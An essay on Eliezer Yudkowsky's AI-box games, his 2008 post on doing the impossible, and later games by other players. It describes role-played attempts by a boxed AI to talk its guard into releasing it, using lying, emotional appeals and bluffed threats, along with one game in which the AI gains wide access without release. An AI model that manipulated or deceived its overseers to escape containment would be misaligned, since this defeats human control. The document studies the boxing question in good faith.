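# Yudkowsky's "Shut up and do the impossible!" and the AI-box experiments

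## The AI-box games: the claim, the rules and the five results

The AI-box game is a two-person role-play that the American AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began running in 2002, and which he called an "experiment". One person, the AI player, plays an AI in a sealed computer that can only exchange text with a guard. The other, the gatekeeper, plays the guard. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to release the AI before time runs out, and otherwise the gatekeeper wins. Yudkowsky played the AI five times, won three games and lost two, and has kept the conversations secret. He used the games as the main example in his October 2008 blog post "Shut up and do the impossible!", which is about working on problems that look hopeless.

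The games grew out of two mailing lists. Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped technology would lift the limits of the human body and mind. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by another subscriber, he came to think that most people cannot reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and he started a separate list, SL4 (short for Shock Level 4), for the most shocking ideas. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first message to 6 February 2000. The list's biggest subject was AI with general, human-like abilities, including whether such an AI would be dangerous by default, as Yudkowsky argued.

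He was thinking mainly of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which the 2002 texts call "transhuman AI". He planned to build one with goals that would be good for humanity. He called this a Friendly AI, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features and mental architecture that he thought would produce it. The Singularity Institute, where he was a research fellow, published the work. The institute, a research non-profit founded in July 2000, is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

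Other people thought it would be easier to build the AI first, in hardware that could affect the world only through one channel to its programmers, and let it out once it had convinced them that it was safe. This strategy is called boxing, and the sealed system is an AI box. Boxing is attractive because a mistake in the AI's goals would stay inside the machine, so nobody would have to get the goals right in advance.

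SL4 subscribers were already arguing about this in June 2001, nine months before the first game. One of them pointed out that an AI is easy to hold if nobody ever means to release it, but that a useful jail needs a door. The AI might give one visitor stock tips, another a mathematical proof and another the formula for a drug against schizophrenia, all without asking for anything, and before long a crowd of grateful people would be demanding its release. This could happen without uncanny powers of persuasion. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would have those too, and he set out to demonstrate this more disputed claim.

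### The claim under test

In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the Extropians list on 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) presented the disagreement as a conversation between an advocate of boxing and a sceptic. The advocate asks why the programmers should not keep the AI in sealed hardware until they are sure of it. The sceptic answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but a transhuman AI would persuade its guards to release it however good the hardware was, because "humans are not secure." The advocate cannot see how talking could make a person open the box against their will. The sceptic replies that it would change what the person wanted.

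The advocate then insists that a guard can always just say no, and cannot imagine anything that even a superintelligence could say to change that. So the sceptic proposes a trial. They will talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with the sceptic playing the AI and the advocate playing the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may resolve beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as they like. If the gatekeeper does not let the AI out, the sceptic pays them $10.

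The games therefore test a narrower claim than "boxing works". The claim is one people make about themselves, that no speaker could talk them into opening the box once they had made up their minds. A single release refutes the person who made it, even if a human plays the AI, because a superintelligence could say anything a human can think of to say. A gatekeeper who holds out against a human has shown much less, since a better talker might still have succeeded.

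### The protocol

The players in the first two games agreed on only two conditions, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future players based on what had happened. He reported that he had voluntarily followed its restrictions on the AI player in both games, and his report is the main evidence that he did. He also said he wished he had thought of the restrictions on the gatekeeper in time. Without them, the first two gatekeepers had, if anything, more room for evasion than the protocol would have given them.

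Under the protocol, the players first announce on a public forum that they are going to play and for what stakes. They then meet in a chat channel that the gatekeeper sets up. The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for an agreed minimum time, and may not, for example, turn away from the screen and listen to classical music. Yudkowsky advised AI players to ask for at least two hours because typing is slower than people expect. The AI cannot lose before the minimum time is up unless its player concedes, so until then the gatekeeper may not threaten to destroy its hardware for asking to be let out. After that, the game continues for as long as the AI player can keep the gatekeeper talking.

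The AI player must win only by talking and must stay within the story. The AI may promise "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the person playing it may not offer the gatekeeper's player $100, get someone else to offer it, or hire thugs. The only real money involved is the stakes, which in 2002 were a "handicap", a sum that the AI player paid if the gatekeeper did not release the AI.

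The gatekeeper must also decide voluntarily to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to another question does not count. The AI player also cannot win with a ruse that would obviously free a real AI, such as persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a nanotechnology device or to grant an "input-only" internet connection through which the AI could still send commands. Yudkowsky said he set all these limits because he was defending the claim that a superintelligence can take over a human mind through a text terminal, and bribery or technical tricks would test something else.

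The gatekeeper may resist in almost any way, including arguing well or badly, refusing without giving a reason, or dropping out of character. But the gatekeeper may not escape the conversation by making demands that nobody could act out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both then treat the cure as delivered. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the players skip ahead a week in the story.

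Both players assume that the gatekeeper has sole authority to decide whether to release the AI. A real AI might do better to persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone, but that would test lax security. The rules also exclude committees, unless the players agree on a variant beforehand. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to respond to "advice" from imaginary friends but may not consult real ones. These restrictions exist because the game was meant to test a boast about one person whose mind was made up.

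The AI player also dictates the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI. A gatekeeper who inspects the source code sees whatever the AI player describes, and cannot announce that the cancer cure has killed all the patients. Yudkowsky reasoned that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts, so an inspection would prove little. The AI player also invents the AI's history, so the gatekeeper cannot declare that the programmers built it to kill people. These powers are less of an advantage than they seem, because the gatekeeper does not have to care and can simply reply, "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out."

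Under what Yudkowsky called the primary rule, the AI player may use any means of persuasion within the limits above, including lying, and is free of the ethical scruples that normally govern an argument. Even a telephone call outside the game to say that the AI is being honest may be a tactic. The guard of a real superintelligence would likewise be unable to tell an honest AI from a dishonest one. If a real emergency requires the two people to trust each other, the AI player can concede. To balance this freedom, the gatekeeper has the last word in any dispute over the rules, though the AI player may try to persuade the gatekeeper to read them differently.

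Afterwards the players publish only the outcome, unless both agree to say more. The loser makes the announcement. Either the gatekeeper sends a message, digitally signed if possible, saying that the AI is out, or the AI player reports that it is not. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for secrecy. The players need not worry about embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness. More important to him, secrecy stops doubters from reading the transcript and deciding that they would have held firm where the gatekeeper gave way. When a subscriber posting as Zero Powers asked on the Extropians list whether the conversations were still secret, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, repeated the second reason and added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives its holder complete control of a computer).

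Keeping the transcripts secret prevents one bad argument against the result, but it also withholds evidence that several good arguments would need. Without a transcript, nobody outside the game can tell whether the gatekeeper yielded to something that would also work on a real guard. Yudkowsky called the games experiments but described their results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He would play only people who advocated boxing as a way to contain a superintelligence and who said they could not imagine how one would persuade them.

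### The five games

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in early July. Each gatekeeper reported on SL4 that he had let the AI out. McFadzean knew about Russell's result but, according to Yudkowsky's later account, did not think it proved anything. Yudkowsky asked whether he believed that a transhuman AI could not persuade him. McFadzean thought it over and said he could not imagine anything it could say that would persuade him, and they settled on $20.

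The other three games are less well documented. They had all been played by the time of Yudkowsky's October 2008 post, in which he wrote that he had never got around to adding them to his page of results. In a reversal of the earlier stakes, people had begun offering to pay him thousands of dollars if he could get out, with $5,000 a typical offer. He played after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money. By his own account, these gatekeepers seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that a superintelligence could not persuade them, which means that he had relaxed his rule about whom he would play. He won against Carl Shulman, an early contributor to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky also wrote for. Then he lost to Russell Wallace and to a player known as D. Alex, and stopped.

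| Gatekeeper | Date | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 | Let the AI out |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 | Let the AI out |
| Carl Shulman | Before October 2008 | Far higher | Let the AI out |
| Russell Wallace | Before October 2008 | Far higher | Kept the AI in |
| D. Alex | Before October 2008 | Far higher | Kept the AI in |

Shulman and Wallace each confirmed their own result in online comments. Wallace, who won as gatekeeper, added that Yudkowsky had used no cheap tricks and had followed the protocol in spirit as well as in letter.

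### Objections on the Extropians list

Yudkowsky announced the first two games and the new protocol to the Extropians list in July 2002, and objections began within a day. Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous. He did not see what a game under these rules could prove, and he asked what would happen if the AI player lied, since agreeing to the protocol might itself be the first lie.

Yudkowsky answered the point about lying first. The AI has not won until the gatekeeper writes to the list to say so, and the gatekeeper decides what counts as a breach. An AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and obtaining that consent "shows something in itself". He also meant the game to refute people who kept saying that they would build an AI and hold it until it convinced them that it was Friendly, and that nothing could persuade them against their will. His reply adequately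 addresses an AI player who breaks the rules, but not a gatekeeper who never had much reason to resist, which was the weakness Hal Finney criticized.

Finney, one of the best-known members of the early community, was friendlier than Wiik, but his questions were harder to answer. Finney (2002) found the results fascinating and said he would never have believed that people who seemed firmly committed could change their minds in two hours. The gatekeepers said they were resolved, but he wondered how firm their commitment had been, what they imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for keeping the AI locked up. A change of mind would impress readers more if they could see how convinced the gatekeeper had been beforehand.

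Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point", promised to suggest it next time, and added Finney's proposal to the protocol page. He also pointed out that McFadzean had given way after about four hours, not two. McFadzean evidently did not give in easily, but he also stayed for some two hours after he could have stopped talking and collected his $20, which suggests he was interested in the argument and not much concerned about the money.

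Anders Sandberg, another subscriber, considered running the game for a group of players, with a committee of gatekeepers and a story that would give them stronger motives to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky said he would like to hear the results but asked Sandberg to report them as role-playing, because a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance. Yudkowsky's own game was meant to settle a dispute, and a finding that the AI player could never win would have been a fair answer.

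Colin Hales objected to the set-up, writing that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected that people would then propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or an AI that learned about the outside world before going into the box. None of these refinements would matter if humans could not keep the AI in.

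This did not satisfy Hales (2002), who thought the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation". He worried more that an AI in sensory isolation might never become intelligent, and that if it did, it would have learned chiefly from deprivation. He compared this to prison, where society locks offenders up among more examples of bad behaviour and gets poor results. He proposed instead an AI that lives outside the box from its first day and learns niceness through openness, though he granted that if this failed "we all die". A two-hour chat could not settle any of that, because the game begins with an AI that has already been educated. Hales wrote "No sale" and saw no reason to try for the $20.

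## The October 2008 post and its advice on impossible problems

Yudkowsky published *Shut up and do the impossible!* on Overcoming Bias on 8 October 2008. It later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009. It is the fifth of six posts in the site's series *Challenging the Difficult*, which is about what it takes to solve a truly difficult problem, and it relies heavily on the two posts before it.

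One of these, *On Doing the Impossible*, came out two days earlier and is partly a memoir. When Yudkowsky first decided to work on AI, he pictured forty years of work, a Manhattan Project and millions of programmers. He later thought this was because he did not understand intelligence, and imagining something huge felt like having an answer. After a year or two, parts of the problem looked small enough for a modest organisation to start on. He also took on questions he had earlier dismissed as impossible, such as how intelligence works in precise terms, so the total work grew even as each piece became less frightening. He concluded that by "impossible" he had only ever meant that he could not see how to do it.

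### Four levels of effort

Yudkowsky ranks four attitudes to a hard problem and uses Japanese names for the lower two. The lowest is *tsuyoku naritai* ("I want to become stronger"), the resolve to do better than last time instead of merely confessing one's failures. The next is *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort made as if one's life were at stake.

The third level is extraordinary effort, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from desperation in *Make an Extraordinary Effort*. Anyone who can summon their willpower for thirty seconds can lift more than usual, but straining will not lift a truck. Lifting a truck requires doing something that nobody taught them and that other people may not understand. Yudkowsky considers extraordinary effort the higher virtue, but also the more dangerous one. Someone who strains too hard may tear a muscle, but a creative idea that goes wrong could blow up the truck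 and the bystanders. He saw no such effort in people who told him that work on Friendly AI was futile because corporations or armies would build the first AIs. He wrote that if he had believed that, he would not have shrugged and gone on his way.

A person can leave their comfort zone, brainstorm for five minutes, reject every idea, truthfully report that they made an extraordinary effort, and still fail. At the fourth level, doing the impossible, the aim is to solve the problem rather than to make an effort.

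### The argument, with the box game as its example

The AI player's task looks hopeless because the gatekeeper can keep typing "no". Yudkowsky quotes members of Something Awful, a comedy forum, who found his wins so baffling that one suspected they were faked. He replies that people who cannot think of an argument that would persuade them have only learned that their own search has not found one yet, which is much weaker than proving that none exists. He does not recommend practising on problems that physics rules out, such as building a perpetual motion machine from gears. But where people are confused about a subject, a problem that looks impossible today may look less so after a year or five years of study.

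Yudkowsky next distinguishes intending to try from intending to win. An AI player who sets out to try can succeed at trying and still be in the box when time is up. He imagines someone objecting that people can't choose to succeed, since some contests cannot be won. He grants the point and repeats the command in his title. In practice, the command means that a person can't stop after a respectable search, as they could if they only intended to try, but has to go on until they have a solution good enough to work.

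Yudkowsky wants people to do this without forgetting why the problem is hard. An AI player who forgets that the gatekeeper can refuse will settle for a weak tactic, such as threatening to destroy the world later or offering a trillion dollars. People guessing how he won often suggest such tactics, and he points out that the gatekeeper would probably just say "no" again. Stating clearly why something cannot be done may also help solve the problem, because in his experience a clear statement often means that a solution is close.

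Yudkowsky says a person must see all the reasons for failure and still intend to succeed. He calls the result an "awful tension", which people may escape by giving up or seizing on the first weak solution. They may also persuade themselves that they are bound to win, and then work less hard because they trust the universe to be fair. Even settling for some chance of success is an escape, since it lets them be certain of at least having tried. Yudkowsky keeps the intention to succeed separate from the expectation of success, and he asks nobody to rate their chances higher than the evidence supports.

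Yudkowsky made a desperate effort in the last two games and lost, which "wrecked" him for that day and the next. He stopped playing because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose, so he wanted people to keep the method for "very special occasions". *On Doing the Impossible* warns more bluntly that most people should stick to the possible most of the time. It adds that talent only gives someone the chance to try, and that they stake years of their life on the attempt.

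### The sense in which Friendly AI is impossible

Late in the post, Yudkowsky states that "building a Friendly AI is impossible" and tells his readers not to panic. He means that nobody can see how to do it and every technique he knows looks inadequate. He writes that it may be beyond human ability, or beyond his own, but that it is "not truly impossible". He puts explaining consciousness in physical terms in the same class, and ranks the box game as about as easy as a problem can be while still seeming impossible. One reader suggested that he put the word "impossible" in quotation marks. Another replied that a problem that merely appears "impossible", in quotation marks, does not intimidate anyone.

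Yudkowsky applied this to the bright ideas people kept bringing him, such as confining the AI to a box, building a community of AIs that would be Friendly as a whole although no member was trustworthy, or just making an AI that does some particular thing. Explaining what was wrong with each would have been "a whole long story", so he gave a general reason for doubt. He argued that Friendly AI is impossible, and that anyone who offers to solve it with an ordinary effort has probably not noticed the difficulty. This applies to boxing because it leaves the problem of the AI's goals unsolved.

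This is in tension with the start of his argument. If calling a problem "impossible" means only that a search has failed, then someone else may have found an easy path that he missed. He allows for this, writing that he supposes a person could take an easy shortcut if there really were one, though he had yet to find any. The rule is best read as a guess that most easy answers to such a problem will be wrong. That is a fair reason to read a proposal sceptically, but it cannot replace the long story about what is wrong with the proposal. Whether a box would hold a superintelligence depends on what the superintelligence could do, not on how easy the box is to build.

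### How much the game can support

Yudkowsky admits that the game "never did seem like an impossible problem" to him. Other people thought it was hopeless, but he won without having to overcome any such belief of his own.

This is good evidence for the opening step, because intelligent people looked for a way the AI player could win, found none, and were wrong. It is poor evidence for the advice about intention. A better test of that advice would need a player who found the game hopeless, adopted the recommended attitude and won, and preferably others who merely tried hard and lost. Yudkowsky's five games offer no such comparison, and he does not say how his attitude differed between the games he won and those he lost.

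Building Friendly AI is also a different sort of problem from winning the AI-box game. The AI player has to change one person's mind, which people do every day, and learns within hours whether it has worked. A player who loses can pay and play again. Nobody has ever built a Friendly superintelligence, and a failed attempt might leave no one alive to try again. Yudkowsky knew the gap was large and said he had picked an example that was not really impossible, but the gap means the game can only illustrate his advice.

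His memoir comes closer to the real problem. As AI began to look less impossible to him, he planned to approach it step by step through open-source software, a strategy he later called "entirely wrong". A problem can look easier because a person understands it better or because they have misunderstood it in a new way, and the two may feel the same to them.

### The missing probability

When people asked Yudkowsky how likely humanity was to survive, and how likely he was to build a Friendly AI, he declined to give a figure. He thought the chance was above zero, since he did not think the task truly impossible. But the "impossible" problems he had already solved were easier, he planned to work longer on this one, and he did not know how to turn that into a number. Any estimate would also depend heavily on his own choices and on things nobody had thought of yet.

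One commenter replied that the "outside view" is best suited to cases with such uncertain probabilities. Taking the outside view means judging a project by how similar projects turned out and ignoring its particular details. For example, a student can better predict when an essay will be finished by checking how late the last few were than by imagining writing this one. Another commenter said that Robin Hanson, the economist who started Overcoming Bias, would disagree with Yudkowsky's refusal.

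Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this three years earlier on the Extropians' mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs data from independent and nearly identical cases, so there could be no outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005), in a post of the same title, answered that looser comparisons are useful too. He proposed looking at situations in which someone had predicted an event and said it was too different from existing events for comparison. This choice is clever because the cases all share the claim that nothing similar has ever happened.

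Yudkowsky set out his side at more length in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which one speaker accepts the outside view for tasks like Christmas shopping, which hardly change from year to year. That speaker argues that a man who always finishes his shopping a day before Christmas should not conclude that he will finish a textbook a day before its deadline. The other speaker replies that textbooks have their own record of far longer delays. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that pointing out a similarity to a supposed precedent settles nothing if the precedent differs from the case at hand in many ways. A commenter, evidently Hanson, replied that this account of him was unfair, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He described the two views as ends of a continuum and said the main issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions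 are.

Yudkowsky is right that the answer depends on the comparison. Friendly AI might belong with ambitious research programmes, predictions of catastrophe or inventions such as the aeroplane, and these would give very different figures. But that is a reason to give a wide range rather than no estimate. A donor choosing between Friendly AI and another cause must compare their chances somehow, and will use an unstated guess if nobody supplies a better one. Yudkowsky's suspicion of easy proposals is itself close to an outside view, since it judges a proposal by its type.

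The method has also had failures. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, recorded Hanson's opinion that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that from an outside view the AI boom at the time looked like earlier ones. AI has since gone far beyond anything those earlier booms produced. This counts against Hanson's forecast, but it does not show that anyone can make powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary dialogue about whether a person can reasonably expect to do better than the outside view suggests.

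### How readers took the advice

Some readers found the advice moving. One admitted to having believed, "with a certain smugness", that Yudkowsky's life's mission was impossible, and promised to use the message. In a comment on *On Doing the Impossible*, Julian Morrison credited the post with a total change of direction. Morrison had tended to give up on even medium-hard problems, and now resolved to treat no obstacle as insurmountable without proof. These comments are good evidence that the posts encouraged people, though neither reader had yet solved anything as a result.

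The shortest objection was that anyone with other reasonable options should skip the impossible and try something possible. It was probably Hanson's, because someone replied "Robin... I completely agree". It hardly conflicts with Yudkowsky's own warning. The two positions differ on whether there are other reasonable options for dealing with superintelligence, and Yudkowsky thought there were none.

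Phil Goetz, another commenter on *On Doing the Impossible*, made a more damaging point. Goetz wrote that philosophers worked on "impossible" problems for thousands of years, that science began when some of them gave up and turned to problems they had a chance of solving, and that this eventually led to solutions for most of the impossible ones. If Goetz is right, working directly on an impossible problem is usually the wrong approach, however determined the person is. Yudkowsky's best answer would be that the indirect route took centuries, and Friendly AI has to come before an unfriendly superintelligence does.

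Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute leaned towards the indirect route in *Hack Away at the Edges* (2011), which encouraged people to work on small pieces of very large problems. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes the blog Cold Takes, went further in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*. He described the temptation to confront a problem that seems impossible and do it anyway, but recommended shrinking from the challenge and returning another day, when one will solve "some problem other than the one you thought you were going for". Yudkowsky would probably call this running away, though Karnofsky was writing about how to form a view on a big question, where changing the question may do no harm.

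Remmelt Ellen attacked the opening step of the argument in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023). Ellen quoted Yudkowsky's remark that an impossible-looking problem may seem less so after a year or five, and asked what researchers should conclude after two decades. They might be making progress, or they might be uncovering ever more sub-problems because nobody can control such a system. Ellen suspected the latter and compared the search for a solution to the search for perpetual motion. The comparison is a fair warning, because people pursued perpetual motion for centuries before physics ruled it out, and it must have looked to them like an ordinary hard problem. But twenty years without a solution is weaker evidence than a physical theory, particularly when few people were working on the problem for most of that time.

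### Yudkowsky's later course

Yudkowsky continued to admire this sort of effort. In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), he used the words "extraordinary effort" for parents who went far outside their routine to save babies from liver damage. But he grew more pessimistic about the main problem, AI alignment, which is the task of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. On 1 April 2022 he published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve it. He included a teasing passage about whether the date made the post a joke, but his later writing leaves little doubt that the pessimism was real.

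Yudkowsky later proposed that people aim for "dignity", which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Raising the odds from one in a million to two in a million therefore counts as much as raising them from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. This gives people a reason to keep working when no single contribution is likely to save anyone. It also departs from his 2008 advice to accept nothing short of winning, since it gives credit for improvements that would most likely still end in defeat. In 2008 he had also refused to put a number on the chance of success, which he now described as roughly zero.

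Yudkowsky later repeated the 2008 post's warning against false solutions in a new form. He told readers not to adopt a doomed plan on the grounds that everyone would die anyway if it failed. He argued that people who reason this way have stopped looking at the real situation and are imagining a more comfortable one.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* responded to Yudkowsky's new pessimism by urging readers not to lean too heavily on his estimates, partly because of his earlier predictions. One of these was a fast take-off, a sudden leap from modest AI to superintelligence. The main claim about it was that being very confident of one in the early or mid-2000s would have been unreasonable, since the arguments still had significant gaps. That is a reason to discount his confidence that people will fail, and it would also have been a reason to discount any confidence that he would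 succeed.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) sets out dozens of obstacles to making a superintelligence safe. He denied that any of them was impossible to overcome in principle, or even beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he claimed that people were not on course to overcome them in time, on the first attempt that mattered. He still used "impossible" as he had in 2008, but he had given up hope that study would make the problem tractable before someone built a superintelligence.

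In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. In 2008 Yudkowsky had hoped that a small, privately funded team might build a Friendly AI first, but by 2025 he wanted nobody to try, including his own side.

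Yudkowsky now applies most of his advice to a different problem, halting AI development worldwide. Many people dismiss a halt as politically impossible, much as others once told him that Friendly AI was futile because companies and armies would get there first. They may be right, but nobody has proved it, so by his original argument a halt is still worth attempting. One important difference from Friendly AI is that governments can fail to agree on a treaty and try again, as long as nobody has built a superintelligent AI.

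## Games by other players and the dispute over what the games show

In July 2002, the month McFadzean let Yudkowsky out, another SL4 subscriber announced a series of games on the list. A commenter on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) later described what seems to be this series, from "extremely fallible memory". In this account, the gatekeepers probably came from outside the community, and all but one let the AI out. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian woman who thought AI research immoral and eventually refused to discuss it. The AI player tried several kinds of AI, some of them completely honest, and the unfriendly ones got out faster on average. If this is right, the player's record was much better than Yudkowsky's. But the account is weak evidence, because it is a half-remembered version of the player's own report, and the commenter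 allowed that the player might have made it all up.

### The later games

Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, played seven games in 2013. He lost the first, as the AI player, but became convinced that winning was "ridiculously easy" compared with what most people assumed. To support this claim, he played again under his own rules. He read Yudkowsky's protocol as allowing a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message without thinking about it, or to look at Facebook during the game. His rules banned both, which he thought very slightly improved the AI player's chances.

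Under the new rules, Tuxedage beat SoundLogic, who had volunteered out of curiosity about what argument could work. Asked later about the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic thought it over and did not stand by it, but denied that it was just a momentary lapse and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase". A real AI would already have escaped by the time its guard reconsidered. Still, SoundLogic's reversal suggests that Tuxedage won by temporarily changing SoundLogic's state of mind rather than by finding a good reason for release.

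So many people then asked to play that Tuxedage chose the two highest bidders, and he lost to both. The stakes were $300 to play and $750 if he won. The first bidder, Alexei, worried that the AI player might invent a backstory that left him no choice, so they agreed that the gatekeeper would decide the facts of the imaginary world. Alexei held out for two and a half hours, though he said he nearly lost a couple of times. The second bidder, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours. He had studied what Tuxedage had published about his methods, misled Tuxedage for half the game, and recognised his main manoeuvre just before it would have worked.

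Before these games, Tuxedage put his chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while the gatekeepers put them at 2% and less than 1%. The gatekeepers won, but both were so impressed that they afterwards gave him an 80% and a 90% chance of beating an average person. Those estimates are high, since he had won only one of his four games as the AI player. Tuxedage wondered whether his opponents were rationalising what they had paid.

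He went on to beat a gatekeeper called DEA7TH and another who stayed anonymous, and gave his final record as three wins and three losses, which counts only his games as the AI player. He had also won once as gatekeeper, against Fjoelsvider, so his full record was four wins and three losses.

Tuxedage never published his logs, but in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) published the logs of a win as the AI over a role-playing partner called Tarwedge. pinkgothic expected to lose, and Tarwedge put the chance of an AI win at 0%. Tarwedge played the head of the project that had built the AI, and pinkgothic appealed mainly to his compassion. He let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes. pinkgothic had said at the start that the AI would lose at two and a half hours, so Tarwedge could have claimed victory two minutes earlier, but he had not looked at the clock.

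Tarwedge's computer restarted during this game, and the two of them had to reconstruct part of the published log from memory. Alexandra Surdina, a colleague who reviewed the game as a neutral party, worried that the scenario had encouraged Tarwedge to trust the AI's engineers by describing them as competent. She doubted that this had decided the result and counted the game as a win.

Besides Tuxedage, at least two AI players have written about losing. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, Double (2022) describes threatening to make the conversation so unpleasant that the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, would rather give in. Double was bluffing. DaemonicSigil acknowledged the threat and waited, and Double eventually forfeited. The two played without the payment, and a third person witnessed the game. One reader complained that the tactic broke the spirit of the test, because a real guard would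 walk away and have the AI shut down. Double agreed but said the aim had been to win.

The other loss, described in *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, took two hours and 20 minutes. The gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucrat, announcing that some tests were illegal and leaving to check other requests with colleagues. Even so, the AI obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules, none of this counts as an escape, because the gatekeeper never decided to let the AI go. A gatekeeper's win may therefore be weak evidence of safety, since a real AI with those powers might not need to be released.

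*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game against a housemate, Ra. They typed to each other on Discord from separate rooms and put no money on the result. Datawitch thought it impossible to lose, and planned to concede any argument that seemed right but refuse to release the AI anyway. Datawitch gave in after about four hours, and later said that Ra's approach would work again, and faster.

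| AI player | Gatekeeper | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuxedage | Not named | January 2013 | Kept the AI in |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2013 | Kept the AI in |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013 | Let the AI out |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | 2013 | Kept the AI in |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | 2013 | Kept the AI in |
| Tuxedage | DEA7TH | 2013 | Let the AI out |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | 2013 | Let the AI out |
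| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | 2015 | Let the AI out |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | 2022 | Kept the AI in |
| Ra | Datawitch | 2024 | Let the AI out |
| Not named | Anonymous | Not known | Kept the AI in |

### Guesses about Yudkowsky's method

Yudkowsky gave only a hint about how he won his own games. He wrote in 2008 that there was "no super-clever special trick", that he had not bribed anyone, and that he "just did it the hard way".

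A commenter quoted this in reply to Timwi's *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), which had suggested a nastier explanation. An AI player could threaten to harm the gatekeeper's family or spread a terrible accusation, neither of which a real boxed AI could do, and any sensible person would rather lose a few dollars. The commenter pointed out that the rules forbid such threats, but Timwi would not accept any account of the conversations without seeing them.

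Timwi also thought the rules let the AI player win immediately, because an AI that can claim to have a cure for cancer can also claim to have a text that compels the reader to release it. Another commenter answered that the AI can only be assumed to produce things both players agree it could produce. A gatekeeper who doubts that such a text could exist doesn't have to accept it, so the AI player still has to persuade the gatekeeper.

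Another guess is that the gatekeepers gave in to publicise the danger of AI. *AI-box experiment*, an article on the sceptical website RationalWiki, lists this among the arguments an AI player can use. It notes that the argument can work even on a gatekeeper who has dropped out of character, if they want more people to worry about AI. The obvious objection is that this breaks the rules, which bar the AI player from offering real-world benefits such as publicity.

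The rule would not stop a gatekeeper from having the same idea unprompted. This is an unlikely explanation for McFadzean, who did not believe a superintelligence could persuade him and so had little reason to advertise the danger. It better fits the beliefs of Datawitch, who already thought a superintelligence could break out, but Datawitch wrote of having played to win.

### Secret logs

Some sceptics doubted that the games had happened. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a poster who claimed to be a scientist asked why anyone should believe a result that rested only on the players' word. Another poster, Arenamontanus, knew some of the people involved and vouched for their sincerity. Even sincere players could run a bad test, however, and a commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that a transcript would let readers look for a bribe or for a gatekeeper who gave in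 too easily. Somebody could forge a transcript, as one of Timwi's critics noted, so readers would still need to trust the players a little, but they would have something to examine.

Yudkowsky's main reason for secrecy was that readers would decide the winning argument would not have worked on them. The response to pinkgothic's logs offers a small test of this. One reader wrote that a person worried about unfriendly AI would never do what Tarwedge did, but also found the logs very convincing evidence that somebody would release a real AI. Another still could not believe the result, but accepted that it was genuine, "unlike with nonpublic iterations". Yudkowsky predicted the first reaction correctly, but publishing the logs also persuaded people whom the result alone would not have.

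Datawitch gave a better reason for secrecy: people talk differently when they expect an audience. Datawitch had said things to Ra that were too private to post. Another commenter added that publication would give the gatekeeper a strong motive to hold out, so as not to become known as the person who let the AI go. Pinkgothic favored openness, thinking that people could learn to resist a tactic only if they knew about it. The win by Tuxedage's anonymous opponent is evidence for this, since he won partly by studying Tuxedage's hints.

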